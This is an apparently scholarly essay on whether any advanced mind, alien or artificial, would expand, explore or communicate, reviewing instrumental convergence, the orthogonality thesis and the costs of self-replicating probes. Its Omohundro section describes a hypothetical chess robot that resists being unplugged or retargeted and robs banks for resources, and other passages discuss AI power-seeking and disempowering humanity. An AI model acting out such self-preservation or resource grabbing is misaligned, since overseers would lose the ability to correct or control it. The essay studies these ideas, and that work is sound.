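# Would Any Advanced Mind Want to Expand, Communicate or Explore?

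## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers, astronomers and AI researchers disagree about whether every sufficiently capable mind, evolved or built, would tend to spread through space, seek contact with other minds and investigate the unknown, whatever its ultimate goals. Some argue that more resources, knowledge and allies make nearly every goal easier to reach, so even minds with nothing else in common would behave alike. Others reply that possible goals vary too widely for such a prediction, or that the drawbacks of these behaviours outweigh the benefits.

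People who search for alien civilisations cannot avoid the question, because what they look for depends on what they think the aliens are doing. Astronomers now know of more than 6,000 planets around other stars, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces of technology that a distant observer might detect. Most searches so far have looked for deliberate signals, chiefly by radio. This is the classic form of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and it depends on the assumption that some aliens want to be heard. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) calls this assumption unlikely. He also thinks it unlikely that the senders would use something like mid-twentieth-century human technology, or that humans would understand the result. History gives his doubts some support. Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo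 Marconi all believed that they had picked up radio signals from Mars, but at frequencies that cannot get through the Earth's upper atmosphere.

The physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch with three colleagues at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, when he suddenly asked "where is everybody?" They all took him to mean extraterrestrials. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates that a single civilisation travelling well below the speed of light could explore the whole disc of the galaxy in 50 million to one billion years. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, yet nobody has found convincing evidence of a visit. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, pieced together the story of the lunch from the three colleagues' letters. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting some answers, including that interstellar flight is "always judged to be not worth the effort". York called this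 memory hazy and told Jones to discount it, but if it was right, the discussion included a guess about alien motives from the start.

Those who study advanced AI have the same problem with minds that nobody has built yet. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists three ways to predict what such a mind would seek. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, it will pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may keep human motives. Even if nobody knows its goals, it may have reason to seek certain things whatever those goals are. Only this last method carries over easily to aliens, which are not copies of humans and whose designers, if they had any, we cannot question. Aliens that evolved presumably had to eat and reproduce, which gives a further clue to what they would seek. Djorgovski regards AI as in effect an alien intelligence made on Earth, and thinks it may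 teach astronomers what to look for.

### Goals, and how an agent weighs them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit a friend wants the ticket only as a way to get there, and wouldn't use it if she were offered a lift. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. For example, one person might study spiders because they fascinate her, and another because he runs a pest-control firm.

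A convergent instrumental goal is an instrumental goal that would serve a wide range of final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which people with very different goals all do because failing to file would interfere with nearly all of them. He chose the example to warn against the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge, because hardly anyone has an urge to file taxes. "Want" doesn't imply an inner urge in this debate either. A mind wants something if it steers towards it, whether or not it feels anything while doing so.

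To get from goals to choices, much of the literature uses expected utility. Take every outcome that an act might lead to, multiply its value to the agent by its probability, and add up the products. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, defines the expected utility of an act A as

Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

where W runs over all the ways the world could turn out, D(W) measures how well W would satisfy the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that the agent does A. A rational agent, on this account, picks the act with the highest total.

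Suppose a walker values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so she takes it. If the chance is 10 per cent, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so she goes without. Her choice changes only because the chance of rain does. Her wants are the same in both cases, and in both she would be glad of the umbrella if it rained. Real agents may not follow expected utility this neatly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) notes that it is not obvious that artificial agents will, though he sets that doubt aside for the sake of argument.

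### Expansion, exploration and communication

Expansion means taking control of matter, energy and space beyond the place where a mind arose. Exploration means using resources to learn about the unknown, with or without taking control of it. Communication means deliberately exchanging information, or trying to, with minds that arose separately. A farmer expands when she buys the field next door, explores when she climbs a hill to look at the next valley and then goes home, and communicates when she writes to a stranger who lives there.

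This last definition leaves out some traffic that would look like communication to an eavesdropper. Military radars and the transmitters that control space missions leak radio waves into space, but nobody means them for aliens. The definition also leaves out messages that settlers send back to their home world, since these are meant for their own kind. The astronomer Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, expects a great deal of such traffic if anyone travels between the stars. Communication does not need a reply. Round trips between inhabited planets would probably take decades to centuries, and Hippke suggests that a one-way archive might be worth more to the receiver than a conversation, much as a modern viewer might prefer recordings of Sophocles' plays to an exchange of short texts with ancient Greece.

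A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. It would fly to a nearby star system, mine what it found there, build more probes and send them on. If the number of probes doubled at each step, then after 38 steps a single probe would have become more probes than there are stars in the galaxy, which Hippke estimates at about 200 billion. The sender has to build only the first one, and this is central to Bostrom's case for expansion. Such a probe could carry cameras or messages as easily as settlers. But it has to take ore and energy from every system where it copies itself, so anyone who explores this way also expands, even if only slightly.

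A mind can explore without expanding. Hippke thinks that telescopes about a kilometre across, or one that used the Sun's gravity as a lens, could produce images of distant planets several pixels wide. But seeing a metre-long organism from another star would require a receiver the size of a Dyson sphere, a structure built around an entire star, and life in an ocean under ice would probably stay hidden from any telescope. A mind that cared enough about such things would have to send probes, but a probe can observe and report home without settling anywhere, and it may well avoid any inhabitants. Hippke sees a clear benefit in secretly watching how other species solve their problems, but finds it quite unclear whether talking to them has any benefit.

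A mind could also settle a whole galaxy without trying to contact anyone, sending its internal messages along tight beams that outsiders would never intercept. Astronomers might still detect it by the waste heat that any large use of energy gives off. It is also possible to communicate without leaving home, as humans did on a small scale when astronomers aimed the Arecibo message, a radio transmission, at a distant cluster of stars.

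Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these behaviours. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) holds that anyone who searches for deliberate signals must assume that aliens share the human aspirations for "enquiry, conquest or colonization of other worlds". But searchers need only assume that some aliens wish to be heard, since a species with no interest in other planets can still run a transmitter. The Drake equation, which has guided most searches since 1961, has a related limitation. Vidal and colleagues point out that in its original form it estimates the number of communicative civilisations and implicitly places each one on its own planet. It therefore leaves out civilisations that settle other planets but send no signals.

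### Useful to have, worth pursuing, pursued on a vast scale

In his official statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Gallow denies that the second claim follows from the first. A billion dollars would help him get much of what he wants, yet he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether a thing is worth pursuing depends on the time and resources it takes, the odds of success, the consequences of failure and what else the agent could be doing. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop advanced technology, because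 that would delay the delivery.

The usefulness of power is also weak evidence that advanced machines will seek it. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful to everyone. But Gallow remarks that birthday candles are useful in that sense too, and nobody concludes from this that advanced machines will collect them.

One reply is that a superintelligent mind could acquire resources and technology at so little cost that it would pursue them almost whenever they were useful. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already making a claim about the agent's desires. This seems only half right. The energy needed to launch a probe depends on engineering, and better engineering can reduce it for every agent. But whether an agent minds using the energy still required depends on what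 else it wants.

Thorstad draws the same line between usefulness and pursuit, and adds a claim about degree. He pursues money in that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people pursue control of the world, partly, he thinks, because most would not enjoy having it. Thorstad is writing about the risk that AI systems might disempower humanity, so his strongest claim is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humankind if they succeeded. The question about minds in general needs a broader version of the claim, because a mind could fill an empty galaxy without harming anyone, and one that never left the Earth could still ruin it.

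For expansion, then, the three claims are these:

- The energy and matter of other star systems would be useful to a mind.
- The mind would probably go and get them, given the costs, the risks and its other options.
- It would keep going on a vast scale, across a galaxy or further.

Each needs more support than the one above it, and an argument can support one without supporting the next. Vidal and colleagues, for instance, say that survival and reproduction will make interstellar travel necessary for any long-lived civilisation. The survival argument is plausible, because stars fade and a civilisation that means to outlast its star has to move. But one move to a neighbouring star would be enough, and a patient civilisation could wait until another star passed close by, when the crossing would take far less time and energy. The need to survive therefore supports pursuit, but not settlement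 of the whole galaxy. The reproduction argument could support wider settlement, but only for a mind that wants descendants, and a designed mind may not want them.

### Four example minds

Arguments about all possible minds are easier to check against specific examples, and Bostrom supplies three. The pi calculator wants to compute digits of pi, which never run out. The homebody cares only about what happens in its home region, such as the planet where it arose, and values anything elsewhere only as a means to that end. The paperclip maker wants exactly 32 paperclips. Its goal is bounded, meaning that it can be completed and a thirty-third paperclip would add nothing.

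Another type of mind is the scholar, which wants knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity, but he allows that someone might deliberately build one that did. The standard way of valuing information counts a fact as worth having only if it could improve some later decision, but the scholar would want the fact even if it couldn't.

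None of the four has expansion or communication as a final goal, and only the scholar has exploration as one. Anyone who predicts that the paperclip maker will launch a self-replicating probe therefore has to explain how the probe would serve its goal and why that would be worth the effort. Gallow points out that even the pi calculator, which could always use another computer, might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to get one.

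## How widely the goals of possible minds could vary

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, there would be a possible mind at almost every point. On this view, a highly intelligent mind could want nothing but 32 paperclips. Some people find this hard to believe, because they expect such a mind to notice that the goal is silly and take up something better, such as art or human happiness. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) relies on Bostrom's thesis to reply that a mind will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, and will not conclude that they are pointless.

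If the thesis is false, there may be a much more direct way to predict what capable minds do. For example, if every mind came to want knowledge for its own sake once it became intelligent enough, every such mind would have a reason to explore, whether or not exploring helped it do anything else.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition the thesis is fairly easy to believe. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes an argument for it by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a machine can work out how many paperclips would result from each action open to it. This is a factual question that someone who hated paperclips could also answer. If the machine's answers control its motors, so that it always takes the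 action that leads to the most paperclips, it is a mind that pursues paperclips. If it counted digits of pi instead, it would be a pi calculator.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a mind could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. This view supports Bostrom's argument, but he does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a mind might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human brain that it has nothing resembling a belief or a desire.

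The thesis is also compatible with goals that seem irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner who arranges his diary so that every painful appointment falls on a Tuesday.

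Bostrom concedes some limits on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A mind has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and this too may take some intelligence. If a mind can modify itself, some combinations will not last. For example, an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably soon make itself stupid.

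Other minds can also make a combination of goal and intelligence unstable. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser, which always wants more paperclips, captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the captive adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Because of cases like this, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) separate a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. Under the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment.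 The weak version requires only that each combination be possible in some environment, so the captive is not a counterexample to it.

Neither version implies that all these minds are equally likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent mind whatever goal one liked, and *Informal Safety Guarantees* warns against expecting something merely because someone could build it. So a person could accept the orthogonality thesis and still predict that nearly all minds that ever exist will want similar things.

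### Evolved minds and built minds

Humans cover only a small part of the range of possible minds. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose brains were nearly identical compared with that whole range. He also borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that the insect would find her attractive, despite its separate evolutionary history.

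Bostrom expects humans to have something in common with an alien that evolved. He would not be very surprised if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators or protecting its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Someone could build one whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

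Natural selection favours creatures that reproduce the most, but creatures do not usually aim at reproduction directly. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes their likes and dislikes as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry because of its taste avoids a poison it may know nothing about. When circumstances change, such likes and dislikes may no longer lead to more offspring. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that the number of human births peaked in 2012 and that forecasters expect the population to start falling within a few generations. So a species could evolve by out-reproducing its rivals and still not want to fill a galaxy with its descendants.

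Vallstrom's main claim about evolved motives is that selection favours cooperation. He imagines two pairs of hunter-gatherers. In each pair, one finds more food than she can use and the other finds nothing. The first pair share the food, so both survive, and the one who was saved returns the favour when their luck reverses. The second pair don't share, so the unlucky hunter starves straight away and the other starves later, when she finds nothing herself. Real hunters face this kind of luck. In a study Vallstrom cites, Hadza hunters of large game succeeded on average once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

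He argues that the same pressure would act on any AI that met the conditions for evolution. A population of AIs would meet them if the AIs copied themselves with variations and some variants left more copies than others. The argument does not apply to a single mind that never copied itself.

Vallstrom also predicts that cooperation will increase as people become richer and safer, but his evidence from humans is mixed. He cites a finding that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. He also cites experiments in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who cannot refuse. The first player gave away a smaller share when the sum was larger.

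Heylighen draws nearly the opposite lesson from natural selection. He argues that selection promotes selfishness because organisms compete for the same resources, and he traces wars, coups and the pursuit of status to this competition. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a group whose members cooperate closely can still fight other groups. But if evolution can produce both cooperation and selfishness, we cannot tell just from knowing that an alien evolved whether it would seize the neighbouring stars or leave them to others. Even a thoroughly cooperative species might settle empty star systems, since doing so would wrong nobody.

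Some goals are very unlikely to evolve. An animal that cared only about counting grains of sand would starve before it had any young. But a species that evolved in the ordinary way could still build a mind with such a goal.

### Would moral knowledge move every mind?

A superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon, whose 2021 paper prompted Häggström's, point out that ethics is one of those domains, so a superintelligence would reason about ethics better than any human. They argue that it would see how wrong it was to kill everyone to make paperclips, and would change its goal.

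Häggström accepts that such a mind could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be its current one. In his other example, a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go might correctly work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, but this would give it no reason to hold back, because it does not care about the commandments.

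This reply assumes that a mind can keep a goal like winning at Go whatever it learns, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. Häggström admits that this makes his argument a little circular. He thinks moral knowledge would move every sufficiently intelligent mind only if three views were all correct: that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them (a form of moral cognitivism), and that any such mind that knows them must act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström doubts that they all hold.

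If every superintelligent mind came to grasp the moral facts and act on them, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not last. Unlike the argument from evolution, this argument would therefore make some combinations of intelligence and goals impossible. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. In Häggström's terms, this means rejecting the second view, that a sufficiently intelligent mind could discover the moral facts.

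Even if every mind converged on the moral truth, we would need to know what that truth was to predict whether they would expand. Suppose it was hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* says this would create strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way for humans and animals, which would leave about a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium. Minds that agreed on this morality would expand about as far as physics allowed, but they would not expand to other worlds if the true morality required leaving those worlds alone.

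Stuart Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there are also possibilities between complete freedom and complete agreement. A mind might keep revising its final goal. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal. If all three moral views are right, every such mind would settle on the same goal. But there might instead be a moderate number of goals on which minds could settle, and the one a mind reached would depend on the goal it started with. There might also be no such goals, in which case its goals would keep changing forever.

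### Would training tie a mind to its task?

Gallow mentions an objection that does not depend on moral truths. A mind trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. He calls this a fair concern and sets it aside only to examine the rest of Bostrom's argument. If the objection is right, other goals are unlikely but still possible, and how unlikely they are depends on how well the training works.

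Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to large language models because they pick up human values along with human knowledge. They learn to predict how human texts continue, and people mostly write what they expect readers to find acceptable. Heylighen is confident that a model asked to design a system to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as raw material.

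Heylighen also argues that no mind could be intelligent without values to guide it to what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences. A mind that tried to examine them all first would never move, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Living things cope because their many likes and fears direct their attention. Heylighen concludes that a mind with one overriding goal would lack this guidance and would never become capable enough to turn the world into paperclips.

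Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, though. The program AlphaZero, which Vallstrom mentions in another context, started from scratch and became superhuman at chess and Go in 24 hours by playing against itself. It learned which positions were promising instead of examining every sequence of moves, and everything it learned served the single aim of winning. So a mind does need shortcuts, but it can derive them from one goal without getting them from humans. Heylighen could reply that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules. Perhaps nobody can build a single-minded superintelligence for the open world with present methods. That would be a good reason to expect few such minds from human laboratories, but alien engineers might have other methods.

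Language models cast doubt on Bostrom's 2012 view that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. If Heylighen is right, developers now get a rough copy of human values almost as a by-product of teaching a system to write. Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares disagree. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their central thesis is that training like today's will produce minds with preferences very different from ours. That critique finds the evidence for the thesis lacking.

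### Possible goals and the goals that arise

Some predictions about goals rest on counting possible goals. According to the essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, the general pattern is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. For example, someone might argue that an advanced AI will probably not care about human welfare because very few possible goals have anything to do with it.

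But what is true of most possible goals may not be true of most goals that actually arise. Libraries contain little gibberish, even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish, because people wrote the books. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives an example from machine learning. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. Of all the ways to answer those 992 correctly, only a vanishingly small fraction also get most other sums right. From that fraction alone, one would expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks learn to do them. Ordinary training does not lead to the bad solutions, although they are possible. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that scored almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on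 anything else.

This is strong evidence against the method of counting, but it does not show that a trained mind will want what its trainers intended. Belrose and Pope themselves call it an open question which patterns in a system's training will prevail in unfamiliar situations, and a probe arriving at another star would be in a very unfamiliar one.

Anyone who treats a mind's goals as random also has to say how likely each goal is. Gallow does this with three conditions, which together spell out what it means to know almost nothing about what a mind wants:

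- An observer expects the mind to be equally satisfied, on average, with every way the world could turn out.
- For each outcome, the mind is as likely to like it more than that average by a given amount as to like it less by the same amount.
- Learning how much the mind likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much it likes any others.

These conditions are useful for proofs, but no known process produces minds that fit them. The third is especially unlike real desires. If a mind loves a world with a million paperclips, it will presumably also love a world that differs only in the position of one grain of sand. Under Gallow's condition, we could not infer anything about its opinion of the second world from its love of the first.

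Another problem with a uniform spread is that the probabilities depend on how minds are grouped. Belrose and Pope illustrate this by noting that any event gets a 50 per cent chance if the only options are that it happens or that it doesn't. Dividing minds into those that want to expand and those that don't gives expansion a probability of one half. Splitting the second group into minds that want to stay at home, minds that want to study and minds that want to count grains of sand, then giving all four groups equal shares, lowers that probability to a quarter, even though the minds themselves are the same.

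A better prediction would start from how minds come to exist. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, the chemical engineer De Visscher (2020) tried to estimate whether the detectable minds in the galaxy are mostly evolved or built. He ran the Drake equation 100,000 times with randomly chosen values for its uncertain terms, once for biological intelligence and once for artificial. In his base case, artificial intelligence dominated the Milky Way in 48.2 per cent of runs and biological intelligence in 15.7 per cent, while 36.1 per cent had neither. The estimated numbers of the two kinds were roughly equal, but he counts artificial intelligence as dominant wherever both are present because he assumes that it spreads faster. His percentages partly rest on the assumption that built minds expand, so they cannot be used as evidence for it.

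His account of where such machines get their goals does not depend on the percentages. In it, a biological species sends out a self-replicating probe to find habitable planets and prepare them for settlement, which improves the species' chances of survival. The probe then acquires two more goals. It tries to preserve itself because this helps its makers, and to become more intelligent because this helps it preserve itself. The original goal comes from creatures that evolved, and the other two follow from it. Even if most minds in the galaxy are artificial, their final goals might vary much less than the orthogonality thesis allows, provided that their makers wanted similar things and knew how to build machines that wanted them too.

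Bostrom describes three ways to predict a mind's behaviour. The first is design, which would work for this probe if someone knew what its makers wanted and trusted their engineering. The second is inheritance, which suits a mind copied from a brain, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later improvements might corrupt its values. Language models may also inherit something, much more loosely, from the people whose writing they learn from. The third is instrumental reasons, the only route left when nobody knows a mind's origins. Bostrom expects this route to work better for more intelligent minds, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them achieve their goals. It can work only if some of the same things would help the pi calculator, the homebody and the sand counter.

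## The argument that almost any goal favours expansion

The pi calculator needs computers, the sand counter needs some way to find and count the grains, and the homebody needs to keep its home region the way it likes it. All of this takes matter, energy, space and time. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro based an early argument for instrumental convergence on this fact. Bostrom later added that a mind with good enough technology could collect the matter and energy of other stars while using very little of its own. Together, these two points form the main argument that minds with unrelated final goals would expand.

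### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He reasons that a system with a goal will do better if it understands how it works and improves itself, and that to do this well it needs a clear statement of its goal. It therefore comes to represent the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and its choices come closer to maximising expected utility. It will then guard the utility function against tampering, because a later version with a different goal would work for something else. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

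*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would win no more games. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to make it play draughts too, because it would play less chess. More computing power would improve its game, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Since nothing in its goal counts against theft, it might break into computers or rob banks to get them.

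Omohundro applies the same reasoning to space, where most resources are. A system will want resources early, so that it can use them for longer and nobody else can take them first. He therefore expects such systems to try to be the first to explore any region. He calls this an exploration drive, but a robot that searches a region to take what it finds there is exploring only as a means of expanding.

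Self-protection is a second reason to spread. Damage usually affects only one place, so a system can make itself safer by putting copies of itself, or other agents that share its goals, in many places. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation occupying only a few stars could still fall victim to a nearby supernova, so it would be rational for it to spread across its galaxy.

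Omohundro's case for acquiring resources depends on a claim in his 2008 paper, quoted in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI. He says that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and that more of these would help with almost any goal. This is hard to dispute, since an agent can usually leave alone whatever it doesn't need. But it only shows that resources are useful to have, so Gallow's objection that useful things may not be worth pursuing still applies.

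Arbital's entry accepts that a strategy has to beat the alternatives, but suggests that "acquire resources" probably does because it is so general. It is hard to think of many goals that a mind would achieve better by never gathering anything. A voyage to another star is a much narrower plan, so it is more likely to lose to some alternative. A mind might do better to get more out of the matter it already has, which would also fit Omohundro's efficiency drive. His chess robot example also helps his argument because the robot wants as many wins as possible, whereas one that wanted to win a single tournament would have far less use for a second star.

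Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" means that the drives are only defaults. Designers can give a system other goals that outweigh them, and Omohundro urges designers to build in cooperative ones. A mind's own final goal can also counteract the drives without a designer's help. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, even if most possible goals would favour doing so. Similarly, a mind that valued untouched stars would leave them alone. Omohundro's argument can therefore show only that most possible minds would expand unless something stopped them, not that all would.

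The Arbital entry suggests a rough way to define "most". It takes goals written as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, excludes those that no mind could work with, and counts a strategy as convergent if at least 90 per cent of the remaining goals seem to call for it. It describes the 90 per cent threshold as arbitrary. Belrose and Pope's objection applies here because this method also counts possible goals, and the goals that actually arise may be nothing like a typical sample of short programs.

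### A single launch

Bostrom says more than Omohundro about why a mind would seek resources. He mostly has in mind a superintelligent singleton, meaning an agent or fully coordinated group that faces no rival able to oppose it. People often accumulate wealth far beyond their needs to gain status, friends or influence. A singleton would lack this motive because it has nobody to impress, but Bostrom thinks it would still be a mistake to expect it to stop once it had enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world to live in.

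He argues first that the value of resources depends on technology. Iron ore is of little use to someone who cannot smelt it. With mature technology, a mind could use matter and energy for almost any purpose. It could run itself faster or for longer, create living or simulated creatures, keep backups of itself or build defences. Projects like these could easily use up more than one planet's resources.

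Mature technology would also let a mind acquire distant resources with little effort, because self-replicating probes would remove the need to build a new ship for every star. Bostrom concludes that a mind could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe by building and launching one successful probe, provided no intelligent life already lived there. He argues that the launch could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful, because the effort required is small and does not grow with the size of the territory.

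If he is right, the mind's infrastructure would fill a sphere that grew at some fraction of the speed of light. It would stop growing only when the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

The pi calculator fits this argument well, because the probes could build computers that worked on pi without its further attention. Gallow worried that it might not want to take time away from its calculations to get another computer, but one launch is a short interruption for a mind that expects to go on calculating for billions of years. The scholar would benefit too, since it could use the new material for laboratories and telescopes and study the places themselves.

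The homebody is a harder case because it places no value on anything outside its home region. Bostrom replies that it could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better ways of arranging its home, and to build ever stronger defences around that home. Each extra computer or wall would add less than the one before, but he thinks the building might continue indefinitely because getting more resources would also keep getting easier.

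This reply has some force, because apart from the material in the first probe, everything the homebody used would come from places it does not care about for their own sake. It would have no reason to leave a distant asteroid alone unless it wanted the asteroid for something else. But the reply assumes that there is always some improvement left to make at home, and that the probes never become a danger to the homebody. If the homebody wanted only a quiet garden that it already knew how to keep, the computers might soon stop producing anything it could use.

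Bostrom argues that even the paperclip maker could use extra resources after making its 32 paperclips, to check that it had made the right number and that each met its specifications. If it assigns a value of 1 to success and 0 to failure, and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, the expected utility of stopping is 0.999. If another round of tests would find and correct 99.9 per cent of any remaining mistakes, the expected utility of testing first is 0.999999. A further round could add at most one millionth. A mind that maximised expected utility would still run it, so long as doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about and no other action was better.

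Wanting to repeat tests does not by itself lead to interstellar travel, though. The paperclip maker could recount its paperclips a million times on the same desk. Material from another star would help only if it allowed a test that the mind could not already perform. Launching a probe might also be risky, since a faulty probe carrying a factory could make a thirty-third paperclip. When the possible gain is a millionth or less, even a very small risk can outweigh it. Bostrom claims only that such a mind "could" pursue unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant downside, which does not imply that it would.

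### What the launches would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg tried to work out how few resources expansion could require. They considered what known physics allows and future engineers might plausibly achieve, rather than what humans can build now. They assumed that humans will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including things that reproduce themselves, and to automate any task people can perform.

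In their main design, the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak, which makes more acorns. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design for a self-replicating probe.

Slowing down at the destination is a much bigger problem than carrying the payload. A probe that used nuclear fission to brake from half the speed of light would have to weigh about 31 tonnes at launch to deliver 30 grams. Braking from 99 per cent of light speed by the same method would take more than the mass of Jupiter. For higher speeds, Armstrong and Sandberg therefore considered fusion and antimatter rockets.

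A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, would fire the probes, so they would not need to carry fuel for the launch. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would power the launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the collectors from material mined on Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. Each batch of collectors would supply energy to mine and launch material for the next, so the work would speed up. On their assumptions, dismantling the whole planet would take just over 31 years.

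They then calculated the cost of sending probes directly to every galaxy that they could ever reach:

| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Present distance of farthest galaxies reached | Galaxies reached | Probes launched | Energy supplied to the probes | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> J | 30 minutes |
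| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> J | 2.3 hours |

These times are for a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into usable energy and a launcher that wastes half of that. The "six hours" in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is the time for the fusion probes, which need the most energy of the three fleets. If the part that copies itself weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take between about 900 and 11,400 years, depending on the rocket. Even that is very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

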